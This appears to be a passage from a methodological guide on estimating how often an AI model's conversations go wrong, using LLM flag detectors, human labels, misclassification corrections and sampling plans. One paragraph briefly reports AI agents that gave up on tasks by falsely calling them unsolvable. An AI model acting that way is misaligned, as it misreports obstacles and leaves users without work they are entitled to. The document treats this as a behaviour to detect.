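Some dismissed flags deserve a second reading too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food-aid programme. One plan reviewed only cases that AI had flagged, and the other added ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI caught 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target under the first plan and 25 under the second. When it caught all of them, 21 and 27 did. The second plan depended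 less on the AI because people could find some of what it missed. But it was more vulnerable to mistakes by the people who handled the flags, since flagged cases got no other review. Similarly, a reviewer who dismisses a flag about a delivery date and closes the conversation may miss the 60 dollar credit further down.

### Testing the detector on labelled conversations

The shop should compare a detector's output with human labels before relying on it. Dubois and colleagues suggest running the detector first, then choosing conversations to label from every category of its output, including borderline cases and conversations it didn't flag. When they needed to detect refusals in cybersecurity tests, searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of them, so they used a language model instead, which reached an F1 of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples.

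When the researchers read the results, they found that their definition of an indirect refusal didn't cover some agents that had abandoned a task by calling it unsolvable. They added this behavior to the definition and ran the detector on the same labelled set again. A team that does this should keep a separate set for the final test, because a detector tuned on a set of conversations will tend to score too well on them. The team should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model behind the detector.

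Testing only on clear examples can overstate how well a model labels conversations. In the patient-message study, people kept 85 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels on 40 messages chosen as clear cases, but only 62 percent on the 300 test messages.

The shop also has to account for how it sampled the conversations. Suppose it labels 100 random flagged conversations and 100 random unflagged ones. It would find about 14 bad ones in the first group and either none or one in the second. If it found one, dividing 14 by 15 would give an estimated recall of 93 percent. But each unflagged conversation in the sample represents 886 conversations, and each flagged one represents 114. With these weights, the estimated recall is 64 percent if the second group has one bad conversation and 100 percent if it has none, while the true recall is 80 percent.

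### From the flag rate to the problem rate

Even if the shop read all 11,400 flagged conversations and judged each one perfectly, it would learn only that 1,600 were bad, not how many bad conversations the detector missed. The detector's recall would be 80 percent if it missed 400 and 29 percent if it missed 4,000.

If the shop knows the detector's error rates, it can work backwards from the flag rate. Write *q* for the flag rate, *b* for the true problem rate, *r* for recall and *s* for specificity, the share of sound conversations that the detector leaves unflagged. Flags come from bad conversations that it catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags:

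$$q = r\,b + (1-s)(1-b)$$

Collecting the terms in *b* gives *q* + *s* − 1 = *b*(*r* + *s* − 1), and therefore

$$b = \frac{q+s-1}{r+s-1} = \frac{\text{flag rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the opening example, this turns a flag rate of 11.4 percent into the correct answer:

$$\frac{0.114+0.90-1}{0.80+0.90-1} = \frac{0.014}{0.70} = 2\%$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. When problems are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity changes the estimate a lot. If a shop still assumes 90 percent but the detector's true specificity is 89 percent, the flag rate will be 12.4 percent and the shop will estimate a problem rate of 3.4 percent. If the true specificity is 91 percent, the estimate will be 0.6 percent. At 92 percent it will be negative, which is at least an obvious error. To measure specificity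 to within one point, the shop would need labels for about 3,500 conversations without problems.

### When the correction is worth using

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) applies the formula to LLM judges and adds a margin of error that allows for chance in both the large set the judge labels and the small set people label. In simulations where the judge had 90 percent recall and 70 percent specificity, the usual 95 percent interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95 percent of the time.

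They also consider skipping the judge and estimating the rate directly from human labels, which is often better for a rare problem. With human labels on 500 randomly chosen conversations, the shop's corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the shop instead counted the bad conversations among those 500, the margin would be a little over one point.

Lee and colleagues' formula implies that when 2 percent of conversations are bad, a judge that is equally accurate on bad and sound conversations has to be right about 98 percent of the time to beat direct counting. When 50 percent are bad, about 85 percent is enough. The researchers tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

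The correction stays accurate when the problem rate changes, if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose bad conversations double from 2 to 4 percent. The flag rate rises only from 11.4 to 12.8 percent, but the formula correctly returns 4 percent. Reusing last month's precision and last month's share of bad unflagged conversations would give an estimate of 2.2 percent and miss most of the increase. For the same reason, a team can measure recall and specificity on a set with extra bad conversations, provided those conversations resemble the ones in its log.

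### Comparisons that come out the wrong way round

The correction depends on the detector making mistakes at the same rates on the labelled set as on the log. This often fails when a company compares two assistants. In Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a study from the job site Indeed released in May 2026, two LLM judges graded answers to exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology, Gemma's accuracy was really 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimated difference in points:

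| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the mistake much larger, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals ran from about −64 points to at least +35, too wide to be useful.

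This is because the formula divides by recall plus specificity minus 1, which magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. That denominator is 0.70 for the shop's detector, but it was 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's biology answers, close to the 0 expected from guessing.

PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat b = \bar y + \lambda\,(q_{\text{log}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

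Here ȳ is the share of conversations in a random sample that people found to be bad, and the bracket is the difference between the flag rates in the whole log and in that sample. The method chooses λ to reduce the margin of error. A weak judge gets a λ near zero, which limits both how much it can harm the estimate and how much it can improve it. For the shop's detector, λ would be about 0.14, and the margin would shrink by only about 5 percent. On the biology questions, PPI++ gave the right direction for the difference but overstated its size.

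A shop could have the same problem after an update. Suppose a new version of its assistant cuts bad conversations from 2 to 1.5 percent, but its wordier style lowers the detector's specificity from 90 to 89 percent. If the shop used the old error rates, it would estimate 2.9 percent and might withdraw the better version. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, reporting them with their margins, and making weaker claims when the rates differ. On mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and the judges' error rates looked similar enough, but the shared correction still wrongly favoured Qwen.

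### Reading a sample of both groups

The shop can avoid assumptions about error rates by drawing random samples from the flagged and the unflagged conversations and weighting the results by the size of each group:

$$\hat b = \frac{N_F}{N}\cdot\frac{x_F}{n_F} + \frac{N_U}{N}\cdot\frac{x_U}{n_U}$$

*N*<sub>F</sub> and *N*<sub>U</sub> are the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and *N* is their total. Reviewers read *n* conversations from each group and find *x* bad ones. The samples have to be random. The highest-scoring flags don't count as a random sample because they were picked for looking suspicious.

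The unflagged group causes most of the uncertainty. A sample of 500 unflagged conversations would contain about two bad ones. Finding two would be consistent with about 40 to 1,270 missed problems in the whole log, and therefore with a recall of 56 to 97 percent. About one sample in ten would contain none, and even then there could be more than 500 missed problems. Human error adds to the uncertainty, because overlooking one of the two bad conversations would halve the estimate of missed problems.

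### Splitting a weekly budget of 500 reviews

Suppose a smaller shop has 100,000 conversations a week, the same detector and the same problem rate. Two part-time reviewers can read 500 conversations between them. They might divide the work as follows, if 10 percent of the safety flags and 30 percent of the highest-scoring other flags are bad:

| Reviews | Conversations | Is the flag visible? | Bad ones expected |
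|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Flags about safety, at a low threshold | Yes, with evidence | 6 |
| 180 | Highest-scoring other flags | Yes, with evidence | 54 |
| 80 | Random flagged conversations | No | 11 |
| 120 | Random unflagged conversations | No | 0 or 1 |
| 30 | Known cases, half of them bad, with feedback afterwards | No | 15, already known |
| 30 | Second readings, including dismissed safety flags | No | Depends on the first readings |

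The reviewers read the random and known conversations in one shuffled list. About 12 percent of that list is bad, compared with less than half a percent if they read only the unflagged conversations. Splitting 200 random reviews into 80 and 120 gives close to the smallest margin of error on the overall problem rate.

Reviewers following this plan find about 71 new bad conversations a week. They could find up to 150 by reading only the highest-scoring flags, though precision would probably be lower further down the list. A shop that already knows its problem rate could shrink the random samples and return them to full size after each update to its assistant or detector.

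One week of random reviews is too few, so the shop should combine several. Suppose that after four weeks its reviewers have found 45 bad conversations among 320 random flagged ones and 2 among 480 random unflagged ones. The estimated problem rate is

$$0.114 \times \frac{45}{320} + 0.886 \times \frac{2}{480} \approx 2.0\%$$

with a margin from about 1.5 to 3.0 percent. Estimated recall is 81 percent, but it could be anywhere from about 55 to 97. If the next four weeks turned up eight bad unflagged conversations instead of two, estimated recall would drop to 52 percent, and the reviewers would have eight examples of what the detector misses.
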